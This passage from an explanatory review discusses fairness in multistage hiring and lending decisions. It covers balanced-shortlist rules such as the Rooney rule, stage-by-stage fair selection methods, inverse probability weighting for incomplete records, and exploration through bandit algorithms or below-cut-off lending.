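| Policy | A admitted | B admitted | Average ability of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test required, everyone can take it | 10.8% | 9.2% | 65.7 |
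| Test required, half of B can take it | 13.9% | 6.1% | 64.6 |
| Test required, a fifth of B can take it | 16.9% | 3.1% | 63.7 |
| Test dropped | 12.6% | 7.4% | 64.2 |

When everyone can take the test, dropping it lowers both B's admission rate and the average ability of admitted students. If fewer than about two-thirds of B can take it, dropping it raises B's admission rate but still lowers average ability somewhat. If fewer than about 35% of B can take it, dropping it raises both.

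The cut-offs depend on the numbers chosen. If the test added little to the information already in the file, it would be worth dropping even at much higher levels of access. Access may also depend on ability, since students who expect a high score have more reason to pay for the test. In that case, the students without access are weaker on average than this example assumes. The test-optional policies that many US colleges adopted are harder to analyse because applicants with low scores could withhold their scores.

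Mocanu's research on public-sector hiring in Brazil gives some evidence that lost information can cancel out a gain in fairness. Limiting evaluators' discretion in existing practices, or adding impartial screening tools, cut the gender gap in hiring by a third. Removing subjective screening tools altogether did not help, because the loss of precision outweighed the reduction in bias.

### Balanced shortlists and biased committees

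An employer can also change whom it interviews rather than what it measures. In 2003 the US National Football League (NFL) adopted the Rooney rule, which required a team looking for a head coach to interview at least one candidate from a racial minority. The league later extended the rule to more jobs and to women. Law firms have a similar policy, the Mansfield rule, under which at least 30% of the candidates considered for leadership roles must come from underrepresented groups. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues report that 56% of S&P 500 companies had an interview-stage policy of this type for senior positions in 2023. *Fair Funnels* (Kim, Long and Tong, 2026) covers bias, performance and interventions in multistage hiring.

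Such rules leave the final decision open, so they appeal to employers that want more diverse staff but can't use hiring quotas. The best-known theoretical argument for them is Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018). As Parasurama and Ipeirotis summarize it, the paper shows that when a committee is implicitly biased, the Rooney rule can increase both the proportion of minority hires and the employer's payoff.

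In a small example, nine people from group A and four from group B apply for one job. Their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100. The committee can rank people correctly within each group, but it undervalues group B so heavily that it never shortlists anyone from B. It gives its three interview places to the best three people from A and hires the best of them, whose quality is 90 on average.

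If the committee must interview someone from B, it drops its third choice from A and invites the best person from B. Assuming interviews reveal everyone's true quality, it then hires the best of all 13 applicants. The average quality of the hire rises to 92.9, and the job goes to someone from B 31% of the time. The rule never leads to a worse hire here because the committee would not have hired its third choice from A anyway.

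If the committee had three jobs and hired everyone it shortlisted, the rule could lower the quality of its hires when few people from B applied. Replacing the third-best person from A, who averages 70, with the best person from B, who averages 80, would still raise quality on average. But with only two applicants from B, the better one would average 67, and the replacement would lower the expected score for that job by 3 points.

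The example depends on the bias disappearing at the interview. If interviewers undervalue people from B as heavily as the shortlisting committee did, the extra interview never leads to a job. This could well be a problem in practice. *Bias in Context*, a meta-analysis of recent hiring experiments that varied candidates' gender and qualifications, concludes that even small biases in evaluation greatly affect who gets hired. Mocanu found that more gender-balanced hiring committees led male evaluators to treat women more favourably at the subjective stages, which can affect the final decision as well as the shortlist.

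Employers can also meet the rule with a token interview. In 2022 Brian Flores, a Black former head coach of the Miami Dolphins, sued the NFL and the New York Giants, alleging that, to satisfy the Rooney rule, the Giants had interviewed him for a job that was never really open to him. A Chicago Booth article describes a more refined constraint, intended to avoid tokenism by making companies include more women who are strong candidates in their interview pools.

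### Equal interviews and unequal hires

Farajollahzadeh and colleagues remove bias from the model and ask whether equal interviewing then leads to equal hiring. In their model, early scores reveal more about group A, and interviews reveal more about group B. After interviewing someone, the employer knows how well that person would suit the job. Suitability has the same distribution in both groups, so an employer that could interview everybody would hire equally from both.

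The applicants in the Phelps example fit this description. The application score leaves uncertainty about an applicant's ability, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points in group A and 7.1 points in group B, and the interview resolves it. Suppose the employer hires everyone whose ability turns out to be 70 or more, which is 2.3% of each group.

If the employer interviews the top tenth of each group, it finds 95% of the best people in A but only 70% of those in B. The other 30% of B's best people had unremarkable applications. B therefore gets 42% of the jobs despite having half the interviews. To find 95% of the best people in B, the employer would have to interview the top 32% of the group, more than three times as many people.

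An employer that wants to find as many people as possible at 70 or above might not split its interviews equally if no rule required it to. The lowest-ranked person in A's top tenth has an estimated ability of 61.5 and a 3% chance of reaching 70. The lowest-ranked person in B's top tenth has a lower estimate, 59.1, but a 6% chance, because that estimate is less certain. The employer therefore gains by giving some of the interviews at the bottom of A's list to people from B. The table shows how it would divide its interviews.

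| Share of all applicants interviewed | A interviewed | B interviewed | A hired | B hired | B's share of hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 39% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 45% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |

When the employer has few places, it prefers people who already look outstanding, and most of them are in A. As places increase, it takes more chances on people in B. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploiting what the employer knows and exploring what it doesn't. Li and colleagues applied a similar idea to the Fortune 500 company's records. They built a résumé screen that gives applicants credit for how good they might turn out to be, and found that it would improve both the quality and the diversity of the people interviewed.

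When the employer in the table interviews a tenth of applicants, 60% of its interviews go to B, but 55% of its jobs go to A. A rule requiring at least half the interviewees to come from B would change nothing. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues prove that this can also happen in their model, in which the employer has a fixed number of jobs and the hiring bar adjusts to match. They also prove that equal interviewing leaves B with a lower hiring rate than A.

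When the rule does change who gets interviewed, borderline candidates in B get interviews that would have gone to borderline candidates in A. Strong candidates in both groups gain, because the employer has given up some of its most promising interviews and the competition for each job is weaker.

### When only the top employer has the rule

Employers seldom all adopt these rules at the same time, so Farajollahzadeh and colleagues add a second employer to their model. Both employers see the same early scores, but each learns something different from its own interviews. Every candidate prefers the same employer, and only that employer has to interview equal numbers from each group.

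Even without the rule, the lower-ranked employer may skip the very best candidates, because the top employer is likely to hire them. It then gives some of its shortlist places to people the top employer won't interview.

The rule can then have the following effects:

1. The top employer stops interviewing some borderline candidates in A and interviews borderline candidates in B instead.
2. The lower employer now faces less competition for those candidates in A and more for those in B.
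3. It moves interviews from B to A, and may end up hiring fewer people from B.

In some of their examples, the two employers together hire fewer people from B than before, because the lower employer cuts back by more than the top employer adds. A borderline candidate in B can also become less likely to find work. Suppose the candidate had a 20% chance of a job with the lower employer, and the rule replaces that interview with one at the top employer, where the chance is 5%. A candidate in A whose interview moves the other way benefits.

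The one-employer result suggests that equal interviewing would not produce equal hiring even if the rule applied to every employer.

### Do these assumptions fit real employers?

The NFL's hiring record seems to show the kind of gap these models predict. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues cite two analyses of data from 2015 to 2022. About one in three interviews was with a Black candidate, but teams hired Black candidates for only 8 of 56 open positions. An interview with a Black candidate was therefore about a third as likely to lead to a job as an interview with anyone else. They also cite a 2022 study by Cecchi-Dimeglio, which found that Mansfield certification made no noticeable difference to law firm diversity.

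But prejudice or token interviews could have produced the same figures. In the analyses of NFL data, race was the most statistically significant difference between the people teams hired and those they didn't. The model shows that a gap can arise without bias, and Farajollahzadeh and colleagues say they set bias and structural barriers aside to study the hiring process itself.

The assumption about information is the most open to question. The justification for giving group A more widely spread early scores is research on the "greater male variability hypothesis", which holds that men's results vary more than women's on many measures. A wider spread makes a score more informative only if the final values are equally spread in both groups. If men's true performance also varied more, the groups' final values would differ, and the model would no longer describe two equally able groups. Evidence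 about men and women also has little bearing on the racial groups that the Rooney rule was designed for.

Many employers have more reliable early information about some groups than others, for instance when recruiters know some universities better. But nobody has measured this difference for most jobs, and the predictions depend on it. If early scores were more informative about B and interviews about A, the advantage would switch to B.

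### Evidence from eight technology companies

Even with equally good information about both groups, a balanced shortlist can lead to unbalanced hires if one group has fewer strong applicants. Suppose the invented employer interviews 4,100 people from each group, taking strong résumés first. A's shortlist has 4,000 strong résumés and 100 weak ones, while B's has 2,000 strong and 2,100 weak. Under its usual rule, the employer then hires 2,240 people from A and 1,940 from B. B's share of hires rises from 40% to 46% but stays below half because people with weak résumés are less likely to interview well. If interview grades had nothing to do with résumés, the two shortlists would do equally well.

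Parasurama and Ipeirotis build their model on the same effect. In it, women and men have equal ability, but fewer women apply. To shortlist equal numbers, a screening algorithm has to accept women with lower scores. A hiring manager then applies a single standard to everyone on the shortlist. The result depends on θ, the correlation between the algorithm's scores and the manager's.

At θ = 0, women on the shortlist are as likely as men to impress the manager, and half the hires are women. At θ = 1, the manager ranks applicants exactly as the algorithm does. If 70 men and 30 women apply and the algorithm shortlists ten of each, the women come from the top third of their group and the men from the top seventh. A manager hiring five people by the same scores would pick, on average, 3.5 men and 1.5 women, the same as with no shortlist rule. Between these extremes, the rule has less effect the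 more the manager and the algorithm agree.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated θ using records from eight US technology companies, covering 799,108 external applicants (40% of them women) for 3,608 postings. The records show only whether each person passed each stage, so the researchers trained a language model on résumés and job descriptions to predict the screeners' decisions, trained another to predict the managers' decisions after the first interview, and converted the predictions into scores.

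The average correlation was 0.43. Parasurama and Ipeirotis then put each posting's correlation into the theoretical model and simulated a balanced shortlist for postings where women were fewer than half the applicants. Women made up 31% of applicants for those jobs, 50% of the balanced shortlist and an estimated 41% of finalists (the people who pass the first interview). They assume that later stages treat men and women alike, so women's share of hires would also be about 41%.

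The last column shows how much of the distance between the applicant share and 50% the rule closes. It comes from their rounded percentages.

| Type of job | Correlation between screener and manager | Women among applicants | Women among finalists, balanced shortlist | Distance to 50% closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 45% | 67% |
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 36% | 48% |
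| Sales and marketing | 0.44 | 36% | 44% | 57% |
| Product and design | 0.44 | 33% | 43% | 59% |
| Customer service | 0.44 | 38% | 47% | 75% |
| Business development | 0.41 | 38% | 45% | 58% |
| Human resources | 0.40 | 41% | 46% | 56% |
| Legal and public relations | 0.35 | 35% | 44% | 60% |
| All | 0.43 | 31% | 41% | 53% |

Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest that résumés show technical skills more clearly than soft skills, so screeners and managers agree more about technical jobs, which have the smallest share of women. But the averages here fit that explanation poorly. Finance has the highest correlation and closes more of the distance than legal jobs, which have the lowest. Engineering closes the least, probably more because few of its applicants are women than because of its correlation, which is close to the average.

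They also compared 254 individual postings, controlling for the share of women among applicants, and found that postings with higher correlations had fewer women among the finalists. Their coefficients imply that raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the share of women by about 9 percentage points, with roughly three-quarters of that drop occurring between 0.2 and 0.4. The finalist shares in this comparison are estimates. If they come from the same theoretical model as the main results, the comparison partly tests the model against its own output.

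The drop in women's share from 50% of the shortlist to 41% of finalists could easily look like bias. Women would pass the manager's stage at 0.69 times men's rate, even though the simulated managers have no preference between men and women. Over both stages, women would get through at about 1.5 times men's rate. An auditor would therefore conclude that the process disadvantages women or that it favours them, depending on whether the audit covered only the second stage or the whole process.

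### How far to trust the 41%

No company in the data tried a balanced shortlist for the study, so the 41% comes from a simulation. It is also based on managers' decisions about only the roughly 118,000 people they considered. Parasurama and Ipeirotis used inverse probability weighting to estimate what managers would have thought of the other applicants. That method is reliable here only if applicants with every combination of recorded characteristics had some chance of reaching a manager, and if screeners acted on recorded information alone.

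The model predicts managers' decisions much less accurately than screeners' decisions, with ranking scores of 0.68 and 0.83, partly because managers learn things in interviews that are not on the résumé. Both sets of predictions are based on résumés and job descriptions, so the correlation between the predictions may overstate how closely managers' actual judgements follow the screening. If it does, a balanced shortlist would help women more than the simulation suggests.

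In Parasurama and Ipeirotis's model, as in Farajollahzadeh and colleagues', women do worse if the screening score predicts the later stage's judgment less accurately for them than for men. The data also allow a rough check of whether it does. The estimated correlations for men and women differed by only 0.007 on average, although the gap for individual postings ranged from −0.4 to 0.2. The two résumé-based models also predicted decisions about equally well for both sexes. These results show little sign of a general difference in how informative men's and women's résumés are, though a test based only on résumés can't show what interviews add for each group.

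### Choosing a shortlist to complement the manager

If agreement between the two stages makes a balanced shortlist less effective, an employer could look for a screening algorithm whose scores agree less with its managers' judgements. Parasurama and Ipeirotis recommend this to improve the quality of hires as well as diversity. Suppose the algorithm's score and the manager's judgement each have a correlation of 0.5 with job performance. If the two are uncorrelated, their best combination has a correlation of 0.71 with performance. If they correlate at 0.43, the combination reaches 0.59, and if they are identical, it stays at 0.5 because the second assessment adds no information.

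It is hard to choose what to train the algorithm on. An algorithm trained on managers' past decisions will match their judgments as closely as possible. Job performance, where it is known, is a better target for accuracy, but the resulting scores may still be close to managers' own assessments. Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest training on both at once, so that the algorithm predicts performance while avoiding what managers would already notice. When the algorithm has only a résumé to work from, making its scores more independent of the manager's judgment can make them less accurate.

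They tested a simpler method called complementary equal selection. It shortlists equal numbers of men and women with high screening scores, while keeping the two groups' predicted manager scores as close together as possible. The women on the shortlist are then about as likely as the men to appeal to the manager. They introduce the approach as a way to find people managers would overlook, but this version works mainly by finding women managers would like.

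They compared the complementary method with six others in a simulation where one model chose the shortlist and another played the manager. Men's and women's scores could have different distributions, unlike in the theoretical model. The complementary method produced the highest share of women among hires at every level of accuracy they tried. Demographic parity slightly reduced the share of women, because screeners at these companies had shortlisted women at a higher rate than men, and parity removed that advantage. Equalizing error rates had little effect because the models' error rates barely differed between the sexes.

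The complementary method reduced the quality of hires only slightly, but the quality figures are the weakest part of the simulation. The records contain no data on job performance, so Parasurama and Ipeirotis generated performance values at random, with chosen correlations to the algorithm's and the manager's scores. An employer would need performance data on its own hires to find out whether the reduction in quality is that small.

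The simulated managers also never react to the new shortlists. Parasurama and Ipeirotis point to research in which affirmative action led people to stigmatize the groups it was meant to help, including members who had not benefited from it. If managers start to assume that women got onto a shortlist because of the rule, they may judge those women more harshly, and fewer women would get jobs than the simulations predict.

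## Learning a better selection rule from incomplete records

A balanced shortlist changes who gets an interview but not how the employer ranks applicants. An employer with several years of records may prefer to learn a better rule from them. The methods for doing so differ mainly in the information they need. One needs only a good prediction of success at each stage, while another also needs each past applicant's chance of being selected. If the old process never selected some kinds of applicant, neither method works for them, and the employer needs new evidence. It can get this by selecting a few people it would normally reject or by comparing recruiters who disagree.

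### Optimizing one stage at a time

Goel and colleagues propose a method called DF², for "detail-free, decentralized and fair", which treats every stage as if it were the last. At stage i the selector knows the features X₁, …, Xᵢ of the people still in the process. It chooses a chance of passing, Dᵢ[j], for each person j, so as to

maximize Σⱼ Dᵢ[j] × P(Y = 1 | X₁, …, Xᵢ for person j),

subject to Σⱼ Dᵢ[j] = αᵢ × n₁ and a fairness condition.

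Here n₁ is the number of original applicants and αᵢ is the share of them that stage i lets through. Since the number let through, αᵢn₁, is fixed, maximizing the sum maximizes precision. The fairness condition is demographic parity or equal opportunity at that stage. This is a linear program because the objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknown chances.

Emelianov and colleagues' method, described earlier, is also a linear program, but it plans all the stages in advance, so it needs the joint distribution P(X₁, X₂), the frequency of each combination of early and later features among all applicants. An employer that deleted the files of rejected applicants cannot recover this distribution. DF² sums over the actual applicants, so it does not need information about them that only the next stage will reveal.

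Suppose again that the employer in the invented pool can interview 8,000 people and hire 4,000, and wants demographic parity. DF² interviews 4,000 people from each group, starting with those who have strong résumés, and then hires the 2,000 most promising interviewees from each. Its precision is 77.0%, the same as the best locally fair rule's.

DF² still needs P(Y = 1 | X₁) at the first stage. As shown earlier, the invented employer overestimates this probability if it kept only its hires' files. The mistake doesn't change the ranking of résumés, so it does no harm under demographic parity. It does some harm under equal opportunity, because the employer then has to estimate how many able people each group contains. With 8,000 interviews, the employer would think it was interviewing 46% of the able applicants in each group, but would actually interview 49.5% in A and 48.3% in B.

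Goel and colleagues present it as an advantage that separate organisations can run the stages without sharing data. For example, a recruitment agency could use the rule to screen résumés while the employer handles the interviews. But training the rule does require shared data, because the agency has to learn how its earlier candidates interviewed and performed, and only the employer can tell it.

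### When the first stage rejects the best finalists

A selector that looks only one stage ahead can make a serious mistake. Suppose an employer has 40 jobs and can interview 100 of 200 applicants. Half the applicants took a familiar course, and each has a 50% chance of success regardless of how the interview goes. The other half are self-taught. Only 40% of them would succeed, but an interview reveals exactly which ones. DF² interviews the applicants who took the course because their success rate is higher, and about 20 of its 40 hires succeed. An employer that knew what interviews reveal would interview the self-taught applicants instead and hire the 40 who would succeed.

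Goel and colleagues rule out such cases with a "coherent features" assumption. Let r₁ = P(Y = 1 | X₁) be a person's predicted success at the first stage and r₂ = P(Y = 1 | X₁, X₂) the prediction at the second. Let δ(α₁) be the first-stage cut-off for the person's group. The assumption is that, for any m′ ≥ m,

P(r₁ ≥ δ(α₁) | r₂ ≥ m′) ≥ P(r₁ ≥ δ(α₁) | r₂ ≥ m).

The assumption is that the better people look at the second stage, the more likely it is that they would have passed the first. The paper calls this fairly weak. The assumption fails in the example because everyone with r₂ = 1 is self-taught and falls below the first cut-off.

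The assumption also fails in group A of the invented pool if the first stage passes only strong résumés. In that group, 69% of applicants whose chance of success is at least 0.5 have strong résumés, but only 57% of those whose chance is at least 0.7 do, because people with weak résumés who interview well are more likely to succeed than people with strong résumés who interview poorly. DF² still found the best locally fair rule there, so the assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

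Under the assumption, Goel and colleagues prove a limit on how often DF² goes wrong. Let D be its final decision on a person and Dᴼ the decision of an all-knowing benchmark, with the same limits on numbers and the same fairness conditions. Then

P(Dᴼ ≠ D) ≤ P(r₁ < δ(α₁) | r₂ = δ(α₂)),

where δ(α₂) is the cut-off that the second stage would use if the first had rejected nobody. The right side is the share of people exactly on the final cut-off whom the first stage would have turned away. People above that cut-off are less likely to have failed the first stage, so this is the worst case.

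The limit is tight when the two predictions agree closely and the last stage is much stricter than the first. Suppose the predictions follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8 and the first stage passes 40% of applicants. The limit is 24% if the employer hires 20% of applicants, and 4% if it hires 5%. With a correlation of 0.5, the limits rise to 42% and 26%, so they guarantee little.

### The tests of DF²

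Goel and colleagues compared DF² with Emelianov and colleagues' method on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data, using the same coarse features and the same artificial stages. In Adult, for instance, the first stage used gender, age and education, and the second added family relationship and native country. The final stage always selected 30% of people, while the first selected between 30% and 100%. DF² matched the earlier method's precision on all three datasets, under both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Tests with three stages gave similar results.

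The results at the two ends of that range were almost inevitable. If the first stage selects 30%, the second cannot reject anyone, and if the first selects everyone, it makes no decision. The results in between are informative, and they suggest that early and later features in these datasets mostly support the same decisions.

Goel and colleagues deleted the records of people with low predicted scores to test other fairness methods, but they describe no such deletion in the tests of DF², so those tests do not show that DF² can learn from incomplete records. The match is evidence that a selector loses little by planning one stage at a time when its predictions are good. Whether an employer could get such predictions from its survivors' records rests on their Proposition 6.

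DF² also came close to a benchmark that had to be fair only at the final stage, although Emelianov and colleagues had found cases where requiring fairness at every stage reduced precision by more than a third. One reason is that Goel and colleagues assume the selector sees the sensitive attribute at the first stage, and in that case requiring fairness at every stage tends to reduce precision less. A selector that knows each applicant's group can set a separate cut-off for each group and still pick the best applicants within it. Goel and colleagues also used one order of features per dataset, while the large losses Emelianov and colleagues found were extremes from a search over many orders.

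### Weighting hires by their chance of selection

Jia and colleagues apply inverse probability weighting to a whole series of stages. For each stage t, they estimate the chance that someone with given features passes, among those who reached it. A person who got through every stage then receives the weight

1 / (chance of passing stage 1 × … × chance of passing stage T).

The lending example used such weights for two kinds of borrower in group A, and the table gives them for every kind of hire. An applicant with a strong résumé who would interview well has a 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 chance of being hired, so each such hire gets a weight of 1 / 0.675 = 1.48.

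| Résumé, interview | Chance of being hired | Weight | Hires | Applicants they stand for | Successful hires | Able applicants they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, good | 67.5% | 1.48 | 1,620 | 2,400 | 1,296 | 1,920 |
| Strong, poor | 22.5% | 4.44 | 360 | 1,600 | 180 | 800 |
| Weak, good | 15.0% | 6.67 | 270 | 1,800 | 189 | 1,260 |
| Weak, poor | 5.0% | 20.00 | 210 | 4,200 | 63 | 1,260 |
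| All | | | 2,460 | 10,000 | 1,728 | 5,240 |

The weighted hires represent all 10,000 applicants, even on the numbers that the employer never saw. To calculate the weights, the employer needs every applicant's résumé and the interview grades of everyone it interviewed.

The employer can use the weights to evaluate a rule it has never used. Suppose it considers interviewing everyone in A and hiring exactly those who interview well. The weighted records show that the rule would select 4,200 people, or 42% of applicants, and that 75.7% of them would succeed. Without weights, the rule appears to select 1,890 of 2,460 people, or 77%, with a success rate of 78.6%. The error in the success rate is modest, but the error in the selection rate is serious for an employer with a fixed number of jobs. If it tuned a rule to select a third of its past hires, the rule would select far less than a third of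 its applicants.

### Training a rule on the weighted records

Jia and colleagues look for a rule for each stage that adds up a person's features with fixed weights and passes everyone whose total is above zero. They maximize weighted precision, with limits on how many people each stage takes and on the gap in equal opportunity at the end. Anyone rejected at one stage cannot pass a later one. Unlike DF², the method sets the rules for all the stages together, so one organisation has to control every stage.

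This problem is much harder to solve than a linear program, because each training record either passes or fails a stage and the solver has to try combinations of passes and fails. With 100 training records, solving it took less than a tenth of a second on average. With 3,000, it took an average of four minutes, which was the time limit, so some of those solutions may not be the best available.

The main test uses simulated applicants from two groups with the same spread of true ability. The first-stage score understates some people's ability, more often in the minority group. The second-stage score takes half a point off everyone in the minority group and adds half a point for everyone else. An "existing policy" then passes people at random, with better odds for higher scores. Of the people it selects, 68.57% are qualified, and its selection rates for qualified people differ by 5.0 percentage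 points between the groups. Trained on 800 records, the weighted method found a rule that raises the qualified share to 76.51% and reduces the gap to 3.1 percentage points.

Those are the gains of 11.6% and 38% in the paper's abstract, but they need some qualification. The existing policy selects nearly at random among applicants with middling scores, so almost any sensible cut-off would be more precise. It also accepts about a third of applicants, while the new rule may accept as few as a fifth, and accepting fewer applicants usually raises precision.

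The new rule also falls well short of what the simulation allows. A rule that ignored the biased second score and took the top fifth on the first would have a precision above 95% and a gap of about 0.02. With no limit on unfairness, the method reached a precision of 95% from the same number of records, but with a gap of 0.174, so the limit seems to have lowered precision by 18 points. Perhaps 800 records were too few to find the better rule, or the cautious approximation that Jia and colleagues use to make the problem solvable excluded it.

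Without weights, the trained rules broke the limits on numbers in every trial. Jia and colleagues then added or removed people at random to meet the limits, which lowered precision to 51% with 800 training records and 16% with 2,000. About 31% of the simulated applicants are qualified, so selecting at random from all of them would give higher precision than 16%. With weights, the rules broke the limits in four of five trials with 100 records but in none with 3,000.

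They also invented selection processes for the Adult, German credit and COMPAS data, with three versions of each. In all nine, the weighted method with a fairness limit had a smaller average gap than the existing policy, and its precision was at least as high. Precision rose from 0.28 to 0.51 in one version of Adult but hardly changed in German credit. The method had only 200 training records each time, and the gaps varied widely from trial to trial. In one version the average gap was 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so an employer running the method once could easily get a rule less fair than the one it replaced.

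All these simulations satisfy the two assumptions the weights depend on, overlap and no unrecorded reasons for selection. Real selection processes often lack overlap and may also involve unrecorded reasons. Even when both assumptions hold, a few people can receive most of the total weight, as happened in Banasik and Crook's lending data.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) argues more generally that standard corrections for selection often fail with selective labels, even if the experts had no unrecorded reasons for their decisions. When experts all reject a type of case, there are no outcomes to reweight. The paper suggests using this agreement as evidence, by treating cases that experts consistently reject as if they were known to have bad outcomes. That may be sensible for doctors who rarely miss a disease, but it would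 be a mistake for the invented employer, because its recruiters mostly agree in rejecting weak résumés and 42% of applicants with weak résumés would succeed.

### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

The next option is to collect the missing outcomes. Li and colleagues treat résumé screening as a contextual bandit problem, in which a selector repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs and sees only the payoffs of those it chose. The selector can exploit what it knows by interviewing the people who look best, or explore by interviewing people it will learn something from. A selector that only exploits may never find out that it underrates some applicants, because it doesn't interview them.

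Their exploring algorithm gives each applicant the score

predicted chance of being hired if interviewed + 1.96 × B,

where B is an exploration bonus. With x for the applicant's features, x̄ for their average and V for a matrix measuring how much each feature has varied among past interviewees,

B = √((x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)).

The bonus is large for someone whose features were rare among past interviewees. Suppose the only feature on file is a theatre degree, which 10 of 1,000 past interviewees had. B is then 0.31 for a theatre graduate and 0.003 for anyone else. Interviewing 90 more theatre graduates lowers their B to 0.10. B works like a standard error, so the algorithm ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their quality, and the estimate becomes less optimistic as evidence comes in.

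Li and colleagues trained this algorithm, and one that used only the prediction, on the 2,617 people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They let both choose among the 39,947 people who applied from January 2018 to April 2019, selecting as many people for interviews each month as the recruiters had. After every 100 applicants, they updated both algorithms with new outcomes.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Share the company would hire |
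|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Algorithm without bonus | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Algorithm with bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The first two columns are simple counts, because the company knew every applicant's race and gender. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Their share of interviews was a third of that under the ordinary algorithm and nearly double it under the exploring one. Although the bonus has no diversity target, it favours whatever was rare, which at this company included being Black or Hispanic.

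The last column is an estimate for the two algorithms, because the company never interviewed most of the applicants they chose. Li and colleagues used inverse probability weighting, which here assumes that recruiters had no unrecorded reasons for choosing whom to interview. That is more plausible than usual, because the recruiters never met applicants and saw mostly the same standardized fields as the researchers. However, the recruiters saw the names of universities, while the researchers had only their rankings. Li and colleagues also report that every applicant the algorithms chose had more than a negligible chance of being selected for an interview by the recruiters.

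No weighting is necessary among people the company interviewed. Li and colleagues ranked these people by the ordinary algorithm and by a model of the recruiters' preferences, and took the top half of each list. The company had hired 17% of those who were only in the algorithm's top half, compared with 7% of those who were only in the top half from the recruiters' model. Both results indicate that the company could choose much better whom to interview. They are weaker evidence for the value of exploration, since the algorithm without an exploration bonus did about as well as the one with it.

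Li and colleagues' study involves hardly any exploration because it uses old records. The algorithms could learn an applicant's outcome only if the recruiters had also interviewed that person. If the exploring algorithm picked 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed only 5 of them, it learned from those 5. Its uncertainty therefore fell more slowly than it would in live use, which kept the exploration bonuses high. The 24.3% could be somewhat too high for the same reason, although Li and colleagues saw no downward trend over the 16 months and no sign that either algorithm was learning.

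To show what learning could do, they simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants, until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring algorithm detected this rise much sooner, because it was already interviewing some of them. When they instead simulated a fall in a minority group's quality, the algorithm selected far fewer of its members, whereas a quota would have kept selecting the same share.

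Li and colleagues tested two other versions that are relevant to how an employer could use this approach legally. When the exploring algorithm had no access to race, ethnicity or gender, it still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had (14%), and the estimated hiring rate fell only slightly. The other version added a quota to the ordinary algorithm so that interviewees matched the applicant pool, and its estimated hiring rate was about 10%, compared with 32% without the quota.

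The change in racial mix cannot explain a drop that large. The quota moved about 17% of interviews from one group to another. Even if the company would have hired everyone who lost an interview and nobody who gained one, the rate would have fallen only to about 15%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to timing, because they applied the quota within every batch of 100 applicants, whether or not the batch contained strong candidates from each group. A quota applied over a longer period might do much better.

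Quality here still means getting hired, not performing well in the job. Only 296 people in the training data had performance ratings. Among them, those the recruiters' model scored highest were less likely to get the top rating. This limited evidence doesn't support the idea that recruiters were passing over likely hires to find better workers.

Exploration can also mean learning more about one applicant before deciding. *Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) studies how to divide a budget among résumé screening, phone interviews and site visits, where each step costs more and reveals more. Its algorithms direct the budget to where extra information is most likely to change the final group. In simulations with data from a large US graduate program in computer science, they either chose better students than the existing process or spent less. An employer using them would have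 avoided the mistake with the self-taught applicants, provided it knew how informative each step was.

### Lending below the cut-off

A lender can explore by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse. It then sees outcomes that it would otherwise have to guess through reject inference. But a bad loan loses the lender money and leaves the borrower in debt, which is more serious than the hour or two an employer loses on a wasted interview.

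Suppose again that group A are loan applicants, and that the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan, loses 2 on a default, and has never lent to anyone with a weak application form. It needs two-thirds of its borrowers to repay to break even. If it lends to 100 random people with weak forms, 42 repay and 58 default, and it loses 74. If it instead sends the same 100 people to the document check and lends only to the 30 who pass, 21 repay and 9 default, and it earns 3.

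The second plan is much cheaper because the lender makes its random decision at a stage where mistakes cost little, then uses what it learns before lending any money. But the lender learns less under this plan. It still has no outcomes for the 70 people who failed the document check, 21 of whom would have repaid. The repayment rate among those who pass is 70%, but an estimate from 30 loans has a standard error of about 8 points. Distinguishing 70% from the break-even rate of 67% would take roughly 750 loans.

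A lender can also explore just below its cut-off, where applicants are only slightly riskier than the ones it accepts. This costs little and helps the lender decide whether to move the cut-off slightly, but the lender learns almost nothing about people much further down. A compromise is to accept, say, 10% of the people just below the line and 1% of the rest, and to record those probabilities. The borrowers accepted from these two groups then get weights of 10 and 100 respectively, and overlap holds because every applicant has some chance of acceptance.

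Accepting even a small number of applicants at random can make other methods usable. In their work on lenders that repeatedly retrain their models, Valdrighi and colleagues put limits on each refused applicant's chance of repaying by assuming that similar people have similar chances. If the chance changes by at most L for each unit of difference between two people, and an accepted borrower at distance d has a chance p, the refused applicant's chance lies between p − Ld and p + Ld. In their simulation, this reduced the average width of the interval from 1 to about 0.08. But with a strict cut-off, data on accepted borrowers alone are not enough to estimate L, so in one version of the test the researchers estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants.

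In the same simulation, one rival method failed without such data. It combined weights with predicted outcomes, which usually protects against errors in either. When the lender used a strict cut-off, the method diverged and produced a very unfair and inaccurate model, probably because its assumptions do not hold when some people have no chance of acceptance.

Real lenders have run such tests, but few examples have been published. The lender in Banasik and Crook's study sometimes accepted almost every applicant. Most of the evidence on how much exploration a lender needs comes from simulations, which leave out what happens to borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues leave the social cost of using a worse model to gather data as a question for future work.

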